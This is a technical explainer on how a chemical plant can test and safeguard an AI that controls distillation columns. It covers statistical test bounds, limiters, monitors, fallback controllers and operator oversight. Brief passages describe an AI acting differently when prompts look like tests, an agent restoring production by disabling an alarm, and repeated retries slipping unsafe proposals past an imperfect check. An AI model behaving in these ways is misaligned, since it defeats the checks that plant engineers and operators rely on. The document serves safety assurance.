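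If the held-out data come from the same records as the training data, they will share any faults in those records. For example, if a temperature sensor has read two degrees low for years, the model will learn from the wrong readings, and the test won't reveal the error because its readings are wrong too. Held-out data are also less useful for testing a controller than for testing a tool that makes predictions, because the records contain the pressures that followed the old controller's steam settings, and the AI would have chosen different settings.

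Engineers usually test conventional software at the edges of its input range and assume that it behaves predictably in between, but a trained model may behave unpredictably there. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a model for predicting stopping distances that is safe across a grid of test conditions except at three separate points. The team would have to test more closely around those points to see how far the unsafe regions extend. Some models also output a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard advise against relying on it in operation because there is little evidence that it matches the chance of the answer being right.

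**Simulation** shows how the AI's choices affect the column. The AI sets the steam flow, the simulated column responds, and the AI receives the new temperatures and pressures. The team can see whether the steam flow starts to oscillate, and can test a loss of cooling a thousand times without endangering anyone.

A simulator won't correctly reproduce anything its builders left out or got wrong, and wear and sensor noise are especially difficult to simulate. If the AI was trained in the simulator used for testing, it may also have learned to exploit that simulator's errors, so the team should test it in a different one. The team can check the second simulator by replaying past process upsets and comparing the simulated pressures with the recorded ones.

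**Hardware in the loop** means connecting real equipment to a simulated plant. For the columns, the team could use the actual control computer, its network and a steam valve. This reveals practical faults, such as a command that arrives late, an AI that restarts with old data, or a wrong label that sends column 1's setting to column 2. The column is still simulated, so this test cannot correct a wrong assumption about how fast its pressure rises. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter.

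In **shadow operation**, the AI receives live data from the real columns and calculates steam settings, while the conventional controller keeps running the plant. The team records the AI's settings and simulates their effects. If the settings would have brought a column to a dangerous pressure with no safeguard acting, the team counts a would-be excursion.

Shadow operation exposes the AI to real feeds, weather and sensor faults, including combinations that nobody thought to simulate. But the AI's decisions are never applied to the columns. If the AI recommends 5% more steam, the next readings still reflect the old controller's setting. An AI that would gradually push a column towards its pressure limit is therefore never tested under the conditions it would create. Shadow operation also cannot show how operators would react to the AI, since it changes nothing they see on the plant.

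### What a year without an excursion proves

Suppose an AI has the same chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the AI handles 300 independent simulated cooling failures without an error, the team can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of such cases. The 1% limit is 3 divided by the 300 tests, and the 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

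For continuous operation, the team needs a rate instead of a chance per trial. If excursions occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in time T is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

λ ≈ 3/T.

The company runs the AI in shadow operation on all three columns for a year and finds no would-be excursion. That is 3 column-years, so the upper bound is

3 ÷ 3 = 1.0 excursion per column-year.

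This is five times the budget of 0.2. To show 0.2, the company would need

3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 column-years

without an excursion, which would take five years on three columns.

The 95% means that an AI with a true rate of 1.0 or more would produce such a clean year at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the AI has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The result also does not show that the AI exceeds its budget, because an AI with a true rate of exactly 0.2 would have a 55% chance of a clean year. The bound is low enough for the larger budget of 2 excursions per column-year, but the company can use that budget only if it proves that the operators respond to the alarm.

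Waiting for the full 15 column-years may not show that the AI meets the budget either. An AI that only just meets it would have a 5% chance of completing them without an excursion. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 0.007 per column-year, 28 times lower than required. If one excursion occurred during that time, the company would need about 24 column-years in total to show a rate of 0.2 or lower.

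### What the bound assumes

The bound of 1.0 applies to future operation only if the year was representative. If cooling fails on each column once in ten years on average, there is a 74% chance that three column-years contain no cooling failure. If none occurred, a clean record is no evidence of how the AI handles one. The team should therefore list the conditions that occurred during the year and separately test the AI on those that did not.

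The model must also stay unchanged. If the supplier retrained it halfway through the year, the new version would have only 1.5 column-years of evidence and a bound of 2.0. Any drift in the plant after release would weaken the evidence too.

Adding together the evidence from the three columns assumes that the columns are similar and that their excursions are independent. A hot week or an unusual feed could make the same model fail on all three at once. For such failures, the company has only one year of evidence, so the bound is 3.0 a year.

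The excursion count depends on a simulation of settings that the AI never applied. If the simulation detected only 80% of real excursions, the bound would rise to 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 per column-year. The team should also define an excursion before the year begins, so that nobody can reclassify one afterwards to improve the result.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Test time grows in proportion to the reliability the company wants to show. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such software would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. That is more than a million years for a single copy, and 10,000 copies running at once would still need 114 years.

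Finding and fixing faults during the test does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs that earlier researchers had fixed one fault at a time, and assumed that the programs would keep improving at the same pace. For one program, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults take longer to appear and removing each one improves reliability less. In one command and control system, after 40 failures, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had achieved. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times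 as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Correcting a fault can introduce a new one, which may be worse. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a correction except to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure. This is a bigger problem for a trained model, because retraining can change its response to every input.

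According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, *IEC 61508* recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Testing is still useful for the columns despite these arguments. A budget of 0.2 excursions per column-year is about one every 44,000 hours, a far easier target than the one Butler and Finelli considered. The budget can be this high because the trip and the relief valve would stop most accidents. If the AI alone had to meet the company's limit of one accident in 100,000 column-years, the test would need 300,000 column-years, or 100,000 years on three columns.

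Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that the results help them decide whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. The column AI might qualify. If it sets the steam once a minute and a computer can simulate that minute in a tenth of a second, 15 column-years would take about nine days. But the resulting bound would apply to real columns only if the simulator reproduced both their physics and the frequency of their upsets.

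### Combining test results with earlier evidence

Unlike the 3/T rule, Bayesian inference uses what engineers knew before the test. It starts with a probability based on that earlier evidence and updates it with the test results. If the starting probability is overconfident, the updated one will be too.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, observe that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability, so expert judgement is likely to remain part of the argument. With conservative Bayesian inference, experts only have to state their confidence in one claim about the failure rate, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that statement.

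Suppose the experts have confidence θ that the column AI's rate is at most 0.02 excursions per column-year, ten times better than the budget. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.02 if they are right. If they are wrong, it is only just above 0.2, where a clean record is most likely to mislead them. After T column-years without an excursion, their confidence that the AI meets the budget is at least

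θe^(−0.02T) ÷ [θe^(−0.02T) + (1 − θ)e^(−0.2T)].

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Confidence after 3 clean column-years | Clean column-years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 16.4 |
| 80% | 87% | 8.7 |
| 90% | 94% | 4.2 |

If the experts have good grounds for their 90% confidence, the company could reach 95% after about 17 months of shadow operation instead of five years. If they start at 50%, it would need longer than under the simple rule. The rate they claim must also be lower than the budget. If the experts could say only that they were 90% confident of a rate of at most 0.2, the clean year would leave the guaranteed figure at 90%, because the true rate might be exactly 0.2.

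The method therefore needs strong evidence from outside the shadow year. A long record of the same model version on similar columns would help, as would independent simulations that match real upsets. A good development process is weaker evidence for AI than for conventional software. Adelard point out that accepted practice for developing AI is still unsettled, and that following it may not remove faults as it does elsewhere. The column AI is new to the site, so its sponsors would find a starting confidence of 90% hard to defend.

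Mathematical proof can also provide evidence. The AMLAS guidance cites a case in which researchers used automated proof tools to rule out inconsistent alerts from a neural network for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Engineers might similarly prove that the steam flow requested by the column AI never exceeds a fixed limit for any readings within a stated range. The proof would not show whether that flow is safe when the condenser is dirty.

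### Language models and agents

Suppose the works also wants a language model to tell technicians which valve isolates a line. Engineers usually build some randomness into such models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC explain, so the same question can produce different answers, and one correct answer proves little. Even after twenty correct answers to the same question, the error rate could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as before.

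Even 300 repetitions would cover only one question in one wording. A technician at night might misspell the equipment number or leave out that the line is hot. Turning off the model's randomness makes its answers repeatable, but a small change in wording could still change the answer. The test needs many questions, several realistic wordings of each, and repeated runs. People usually have to judge the answers, which limits how many a company can test. The company could have another model judge them, but would first have to compare that model's verdicts with its own engineers' verdicts.

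The scoring can also reward guessing. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses the other 20, getting five right. It scores 85% and gives 15 wrong answers. Another model answers the same 80 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It scores 80% but gives no wrong answers that could send a technician to the wrong valve. A gate team should therefore count wrong answers and refusals separately. It should also include questions that the manuals do not answer, since the only safe response to those is to decline.

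A language model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Test questions are often tidier than real ones and may refer to equipment that does not exist. If the model makes fewer errors on prompts that look like tests, the measured error rate will be too low, and adding more questions of the same kind will not correct this. The team can reduce this risk by using real questions from the site's records and checking a sample of answers in shadow operation, where the inputs are real.

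Agents are harder to test because they carry out several steps. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time, assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. The team also has to examine how the agent reached its result, because an agent that restores production by disabling an alarm may pass a test that checks only whether production resumed.

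Shadow operation is less useful for agents, because each step depends on the result of the last. If an agent proposes closing a valve and nobody closes it, the plant data won't show the effects the agent expects, so its next steps are weak evidence of how it would behave in use. The team has to let the agent complete whole tasks on a copy of the plant's systems, but the agent may recognise the test from signs that the copy is not the real plant.

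## Checking the safeguards that do not depend on the AI

After a clean year of shadow operation, the company could say only that the column AI causes at most 1.0 dangerous excursion per column-year, five times its budget. It could keep testing for years or strengthen the equipment that stops an excursion from becoming an accident. Adelard expect most of the confidence in safety to come from the wider system around the AI. The gate team therefore has to check that the safeguards work and that whatever makes the AI fail would not also disable them.

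### Three claims a company can make

Adelard describes three claims that can justify using an AI whose output may be wrong. A company can make different claims about different hazards in the same plant.

One claim is that the plant stays safe whatever the AI does. To support this, the company has to know every output the AI can produce and show that all of them are safe. A cap in conventional software or a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow can make this possible. If the AI sets several values, every combination has to be safe, so the claim suits only AI with simple outputs. The claim fails for overpressure in the columns, because a steam flow that is safe with full cooling can be dangerous without it.

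A company can also accept that the AI could cause harm and claim that other components will prevent that harm. It then needs evidence that these components detect the AI's errors in time, bring the plant to a safe state and do not fail for the same reason as the AI. The case for the column AI depends on this claim.

The remaining claim is that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. The company has to estimate both, including the risk of recovering from a failure. For example, a robot can spare workers from entering a radioactive area, but if it keeps breaking down and they have to fetch it, their exposure may not fall. The column AI saves steam but removes no hazard, so its sponsors cannot make this claim.

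### Limiters on the AI's output

The column AI's commands pass through a limiter on their way to the steam valve. If a command is below the cap, the limiter lets it through. Otherwise, it sends the cap value. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call this clamping in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

They also explain why a plant within its limits can still be in danger. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. Similarly, a column that has just lost its cooling may still be at normal pressure. The limiter therefore lowers its cap as the pressure rises, and the team has to check that it starts lowering the cap early enough.

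To test the limiter, a reviewer sends it commands above the cap, blank values and rapid changes, and measures the flow at the real steam valve. The reviewer also logs in with the AI's own account and tries to change the cap. If the change goes through, a faulty AI or an attacker who controls it could remove the safeguard.

The limiter can also cause trouble when it works as designed. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out that filtering a stable controller's commands can make the system oscillate, drift without bound or settle at the wrong point. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) list rapid switching as a drawback of such filters. On a column, the limiter might cut the steam and make the product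 less pure, and the AI might respond by calling for more steam. The team should therefore run the AI, the limiter and a simulated column together for long periods, especially under conditions where the AI keeps calling for more steam than the cap allows.

### Tight limits and lost benefits

Tighter limits are easier to defend but leave the AI less room to be useful. An upper cap on steam restricts the column AI only slightly, because the AI saves energy by using less steam than the operators did. A lower limit restricts it more, but the plant needs one because too little steam creates the storage-tank hazard.

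Suppose operators normally set 10 tonnes of steam an hour. The easiest feed needs 8 tonnes to keep the product pure, and the most difficult needs 9.5. A fixed lower limit of 9.5 tonnes is safe for every feed, but it lets the AI save only half a tonne on the easiest feed, a quarter of what is possible. A limit that varies with the feed would recover most of the saving, but the limiter would then need a reliable measurement of the feed and more complicated logic, which would give it more ways to fail.

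The gate team should measure the AI's savings with the final limits in place. Otherwise, sponsors may present savings from a trial with loose limits alongside safety evidence that assumes tight ones.

### Monitors

A monitor checks for signs of trouble and, if it finds any, switches the AI off or raises an alarm. Adelard distinguishes monitors of the AI's inputs, of its internal state and of its behaviour.

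An input monitor checks that the plant is inside the operating envelope. For the columns, it can switch the AI off during a start-up or when a temperature sensor gives an impossible reading. A reviewer can test it by replaying recorded start-ups and by disconnecting sensors one at a time. The reviewer should also consider the readings together. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 13 measured values, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values at the same time only about 51% of the time.

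Range checks miss unusual combinations of individually normal readings, such as a hot day with a dirty condenser and a heavy feed. Developers have built detectors designed to flag unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. Adelard advise against relying heavily on them, because a detector that learns from the training data will have the same gaps. If the data wrongly include a broken sensor's readings as normal, the detector will accept them too. Some detectors also make the AI less accurate.

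Monitors of the AI's internal state usually depend on a confidence score. The AI produces this score, or a program calculates it from the AI's outputs, so a fault that makes the steam setting wrong can also make the score wrong. Reviewers can check how useful the score is by counting how many of the AI's errors in earlier tests came with low confidence.

A low score can still be an extra reason to switch the AI off, but a high score must never excuse the AI from a check. Otherwise, the safeguard would not apply when the AI is confidently wrong. Wan and colleagues treat such a waiver as a bypass.

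A behaviour monitor watches the AI's commands and their effects, for instance how fast the steam flow changes and whether the pressure keeps rising. It deserves more credit because it can be a simple conventional program with its own sensors. It can check only whether a steam flow breaks a limit that engineers set in advance, not whether that flow is the best one.

No monitor can distinguish two plant states that produce the same readings. Wan and colleagues prove this for an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another:

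a + b + δ ≥ 1

Here a is the highest acceptable chance of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous state, b is the chance of refusing the action in the safe state, and δ measures how different the readings are in the two states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). In the earlier example of unmeasured cooling work on column 2, δ is 0 until the pressure begins to change, so until then a monitor that permits a high steam flow 99% of the time with full cooling will also permit it 99% of the time with reduced cooling. The company could use one of the hazard study's remedies (adding a cooling-water sensor or switching the AI off), or it could permit only flows that are safe in both states.

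### Checks that an AI can retry

Some newer designs check each of the AI's proposals before it reaches the plant. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that proposes how to recover from a fault and an external program that checks every proposal. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a rejected plan goes back to the AI with the reasons for the rejection, and the AI tries again. If the AI finds no safe plan in time, the safety system takes over.

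Retrying can defeat a check that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a check accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If its errors are independent and the AI submits ten unsafe proposals in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With 50 proposals, the chance that the check passes at least one unsafe action is 92%. Wan and colleagues address this by computing the whole set of safe actions from the plant's state, without looking at the proposals, and controlling the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the AI may retry, and test the check with a long series of bad proposals instead of one at a time.

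### Handing over to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to check whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground, which is much easier than assessing whether the pilot was flying well.

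Engineers call this runtime assurance. In one common form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor watches it, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the plant reaches a state it cannot recover from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict what the learned controller may do rather than to verify it fully. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a version for chemical processes that accepts a learned controller's action only if it meets set conditions for stability and safety.

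The columns already have a suitable backup in the conventional controller. The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because the pressure goes on rising while the monitor waits for its next check and while the backup reduces the steam. The latest safe switching point is

trip pressure − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to stop the rise).

Suppose the columns run at 4.0 bar and the trip acts at 5.0 bar. After a partial loss of cooling, the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a minute. The monitor checks once a minute, and the conventional controller needs up to three minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must then hand over at

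5.0 − 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 4.6 bar.

If a total loss of cooling raised the pressure by 0.3 bar a minute, the switching point would be 3.8 bar. That is below the normal pressure, so the AI could never run. The company could make the handover faster or rely on the trip to handle a total loss of cooling. Jäger and colleagues describe the same limitation in Simplex designs generally, where the complex controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers have established which states the backup can recover from.

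Wan and colleagues show that a company could replace the AI without repeating the safety argument if the gate is good enough. The AI must have no other route to the equipment, the gate must stay reliable whatever the AI proposes, and a verified fallback must be ready. The column limiter is not reliable enough because it may fail one time in ten, so a new AI that triggered it more often would cause more accidents, as in the petrol tank example.

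### Testing the fallback

The plant's safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise. A fallback that is only written down may not work when operators need it.

The team can test the switchover by cutting the AI's power, disconnecting its network and freezing its output. A frozen output is the hardest of these failures to notice because the last steam setting still looks normal. If the AI also sends a counter that increases every few seconds, the control system can switch over when the counter stops.

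The tests should start from the worst state in which the AI may leave the column, such as 4.6 bar on a hot day with a dirty condenser. Engineers tuned the conventional controller for a column with plenty of steam, and it may perform badly on one that the AI has run closer to its limits. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) requires a backup controller to return the system to its normal region by a deadline, without leaving the safe region on the way. Both conditions would also work as pass marks here.

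Switching back to the AI also needs a rule. If the AI regains control as soon as the pressure is normal, the two controllers may keep alternating. If it has to wait too long, the plant loses the benefit of using it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports a 12.45-second wait in backup mode during tests with a path-following robot and treats it as a limitation of the design. A slow process such as distillation would probably need a much longer wait.

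Shutting off the steam is a safe last resort for the columns, but other processes can become more dangerous when they stop. If a plant has no conventional controller that can do the AI's job, operators have to take over, and the team must check that they can.

### Results from simulated plants

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a safeguard that does not depend on the AI, using a simulated distillation column. A language model proposed purity targets every five minutes. Before a target took effect, a program copied the column's current state, simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits. If the simulation broke any limit, the program kept the last target it had accepted.

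The check sharply reduced the largest errors. At one operating point, the language model sometimes treated a disturbance as a new target and let the purity drift. The worst purity error, added up over an hour, was 11.46 without the check and 0.774 with it.

But the program did not bring the column back to its specification. Each early step of the drift looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the program accepted it. By the time it blocked a step, the last target it had accepted was already wrong. Adding one line to the model's instructions worked better against the cause of the drift, which fell from six runs out of ten to none.

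Of the program's 590 blocks in the main series of runs, 534 occurred because the purity target was exactly on a safety limit. Ordinary control overshot the limit slightly, and the program rejected the result. At another operating point, this happened to the first target in all 50 runs, so the column could not operate. In 221 cases, the program blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same one. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how many accidents a safeguard would prevent, and a plant should keep its targets some distance inside its limits.

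The simulation in Rosenthal's program was also an exact copy of the simulated column, an advantage that no real plant has. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. On a real column, the team would have to repeat the test with a model that was wrong in realistic ways, such as one that assumed a clean condenser.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for deciding whether to use a learned controller. The tests used a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant simulation. The method could approve the controller, reject it or abstain, in which case conventional control ran the plant. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% were unsafe.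 The plants fell back to conventional control in 11.4% of episodes.

An approval of this kind cannot replace a trip because it depends on knowing the plant's conditions in advance and allows some failures. When conditions differed by 30% from those the approval assumed, unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%. The method counted a controller as unsafe only if it failed in more than 5% of test scenarios.

### Independence and common-cause failure

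A trip can fail without anyone noticing until a technician tests it or the plant needs it. Suppose a hidden fault disables a column's trip once in 100 years on average, and technicians test the trip every year. A fault lasts about half a year on average before a test finds it, so the PFD is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the company tested every two years, the PFD would double and the AI's budget would halve to 0.1 excursions per column-year. The reviewer should read the test records as well as the design. Each test should cover everything from the sensor to the valve, because testing only the electronics would miss a stuck valve.

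The limiter could be an additional safeguard with a PFD of 0.1. Thirty successful tests would support that figure with 95% confidence, but only if they covered independent, realistic situations rather than repeating one test. The company may claim the 0.1 only if the AI cannot alter the limiter and the limiter shares no sensor, power supply or logic with the trip.

A shared pressure sensor shows why. Suppose the sensor sticks at a low reading often enough to account for 0.002 of the trip's PFD of 0.005. When it sticks, the limiter and the trip fail together. The trip's other faults account for the remaining 0.003, and the limiter stops about nine in ten of those excursions. The chance that both fail is therefore about

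0.002 + 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0023,

instead of 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The relief valve, with its PFD of 0.01, is the last safeguard in each row of the table.

| Arrangement | Limiter and trip both fail | Relief valve fails too | Excursions allowed per column-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter | 0.005 (trip alone) | 0.00005 | 0.2 |
| Limiter with its own sensor | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 2 |
| Limiter that shares the trip's sensor | 0.0023 | 0.000023 | 0.4 |

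The shared sensor removes most of the limiter's benefit. The figure of 0.4 also depends on a guess about how often the sensor causes the trip to fail, and a shared power supply or program would lower it further. The company therefore counts no benefit from a limiter that shares any of these parts, and the budget stays at 0.2.

The danger is greater if the AI reads that sensor too. With yearly tests, a contribution of 0.002 means that the sensor sticks about once in 250 years. If the AI responds to the low reading by raising the steam, the same fault causes the excursion and disables both the limiter and the trip. Only the relief valve remains, unless the operators notice from other instruments. The expected accident frequency is

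0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004 per column-year,

four times the company's limit, from this fault alone. The budget calculation misses it by treating the excursion and the trip's failure as unrelated. The shadow year would probably miss it as well, since the chance of the sensor sticking in three column-years is only about 1%.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Separate sensors reduce the risk but do not remove it. Dirt can block a pipe that feeds both, or a technician can miscalibrate both on the same day. A reviewer can look for such causes by tracing each safeguard from its sensor to its valve, then disconnecting each shared part in turn to see which safeguards still work. The limiter and the trip also need separate valves, because one stuck valve would disable both if they shared it.

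Adding a second AI to check the first is a weak defence against failures that share a cause. Adelard suggest that training two models on different subsets of the data may make them fail differently, but nobody can predict by how much, and the team would have to test each model separately. If the training data never included a dirty condenser, both models could make the same mistake.

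## Checking that people can oversee the AI

If the company could prove that operators respond in time to a column's pressure alarm nine times out of ten, the AI's limit would rise from 0.2 to 2 dangerous excursions per column-year, and the clean year of shadow operation would be enough to show that the AI meets that limit. The sponsors therefore have a strong incentive to claim that operators are this reliable.

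The gate team should treat the operators' response as a safety function, like the trip, with a defined task, a time limit and a measured failure rate. British chemical sites already have to do this for other work. The Chemical Industries Association's *Human Factors* says companies have a duty to provide evidence that people reliably perform tasks that could start or limit a major accident. A statement that "an operator supervises the AI at all times" is not evidence that anyone can do so.

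### Five conditions for oversight

An operator can stop an AI's error from causing harm only if all five conditions in the table hold.

| Condition | How it could fail on the columns | Proof the team asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The steam is slightly too high and looks like any other setting | Share of planted errors that operators report, and how long they take |
| Diagnose it | The crew blames a faulty sensor while the cooling is failing | Simulator runs in which different faults give similar readings |
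| Have time to act | The pressure reaches the trip before anyone cuts the steam | Response times, including the slowest, compared with the fastest pressure rise |
| Have the authority and means to override | The off switch needs a password that only the day supervisor knows | A written right to switch the AI off, and a test of the switch from the operator's usual seat |
| Run the plant without the AI | Nobody on the shift has chosen a steam flow for a year | Regular operation without the AI, and simulated upsets with it switched off |

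Operators can succeed only if all the conditions hold at once. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, operators would succeed about 77% of the time, too seldom for a PFD of 0.1.

Operators do not need a complete diagnosis before they intervene. Adelard distinguish between controlling an error, which stops it from doing more harm, and explaining and correcting it. An operator who sees the pressure rising can cut the steam without knowing why the AI raised it, and engineers can look for the cause the next day. Adelard also want operators to challenge the system when they suspect a problem, even if nothing turns out to be wrong. A site that criticises operators for every unnecessary override will discourage such challenges.

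The team can use safety-critical task analysis to find out what the task demands. *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), by UKOPA, an association of British pipeline operators, describes the procedure. Analysts choose the tasks that matter for major accidents, break each into steps while walking through it, and look for errors people could make. They then act to reduce the risk and follow up on those actions. When walking through how to cut the steam, they might discover that the operator has to open two screens, one of which is hard to find.

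The team should also look at the whole control room. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking that a control centre can cope with normal running, start-up, maintenance, disturbances and shutdown. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) adds that oversight depends on staffing, training and responsibilities as well as system design. Evidence from a shift with three operators may therefore not apply to a night shift with one.

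### Watching a system that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies.

Monitoring is one of these leftover tasks. According to Bainbridge, experiments show that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display, but somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

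Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. As dirt builds up in a condenser, the column AI might keep trimming the steam to hold the pressure normal. The operators would see nothing unusual until the AI could not trim the steam any further. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements, and that it fail obviously.

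She also describes a deeper difficulty, which is that companies install computers to make certain decisions better or faster than people can, and then ask people to check those decisions. People can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but they cannot verify each decision as it happens. If nobody knows the right steam flow for today's feed, an operator cannot tell that the AI's choice is 3% too high.

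Bainbridge drew on earlier research and did not test AI, but recent data on monitoring are consistent with her argument. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two experiments done for the US nuclear regulator in a simulated control room. In the second, participants got 83% of tasks right when they had to watch instruments for a change, compared with 97% when they had to change the plant's power. They also had to acknowledge changes on a separate group of gauges while doing their main work, and did so only 58% of the time.

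### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Murray's *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment at the University of California, Merced, in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions. About two-thirds of them changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had warned them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. A warning in a training course is therefore weak evidence that operators will resist bad advice, although trained operators on their own plant might do better.

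People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises studies in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions and judges ignored helpful recommendations about bail. It also cites a 2025 review that found too little reliance was more common than too much, though this depended heavily on the setting. At a plant, an operator who distrusts a leak detector may dismiss a real leak. The gate team should therefore count both the wrong recommendations operators accept and the right ones they reject.

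AI assistance can help people overall even when they follow some bad advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed court cases with and without AI recommendations. The assisted reviewers caught most of the wrong recommendations, and they gained more accuracy from the correct ones than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

This result is encouraging for office work, where the documents do not change while the reviewer thinks. The balance could be different on a column, because one missed rise in pressure can outweigh fifty avoided losses of purity.

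Adding a second operator may help less than expected. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) points out that flawed AI guidance can lead several operators into the same error. If two people each miss 10% of errors independently, both miss only 1%, but if they read the same convincing recommendation, the chance that both miss an error could be close to 10%. A second person provides a better check if they look at the raw instruments before seeing the AI's recommendation.

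### Control-room experiments with AI support

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested operator support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of their 92 participants were chemical engineering students, and the analysis used data from 87. The researchers divided them into four groups:

- ordinary alarms and paper procedures;
- alarms with the less important ones filtered out, and paper procedures;
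- filtered alarms and procedures on a screen;
- filtered alarms, procedures on a screen, and an AI that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave the steps to recover.

Each participant dealt with three faults. In one, a tank's automatic pressure control failed. In another, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the participant had to switch to a slow backup. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to repair the cooling.

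With the two tank faults, participants who had the AI reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. After the loss of nitrogen, they also adjusted the pump more accurately and ended with the plant in a safer state. In the alarm flood, the AI's only significant effect was that participants acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly reduce the error rate for any of the three faults.

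Filtering the alarms, a much simpler measure, did reduce errors in the flood. But the researchers made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and one or two would probably have looked significant by chance, so this result could be one of them. With only 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. A company can still reasonably ask whether better alarms would help its operators more than an AI would.

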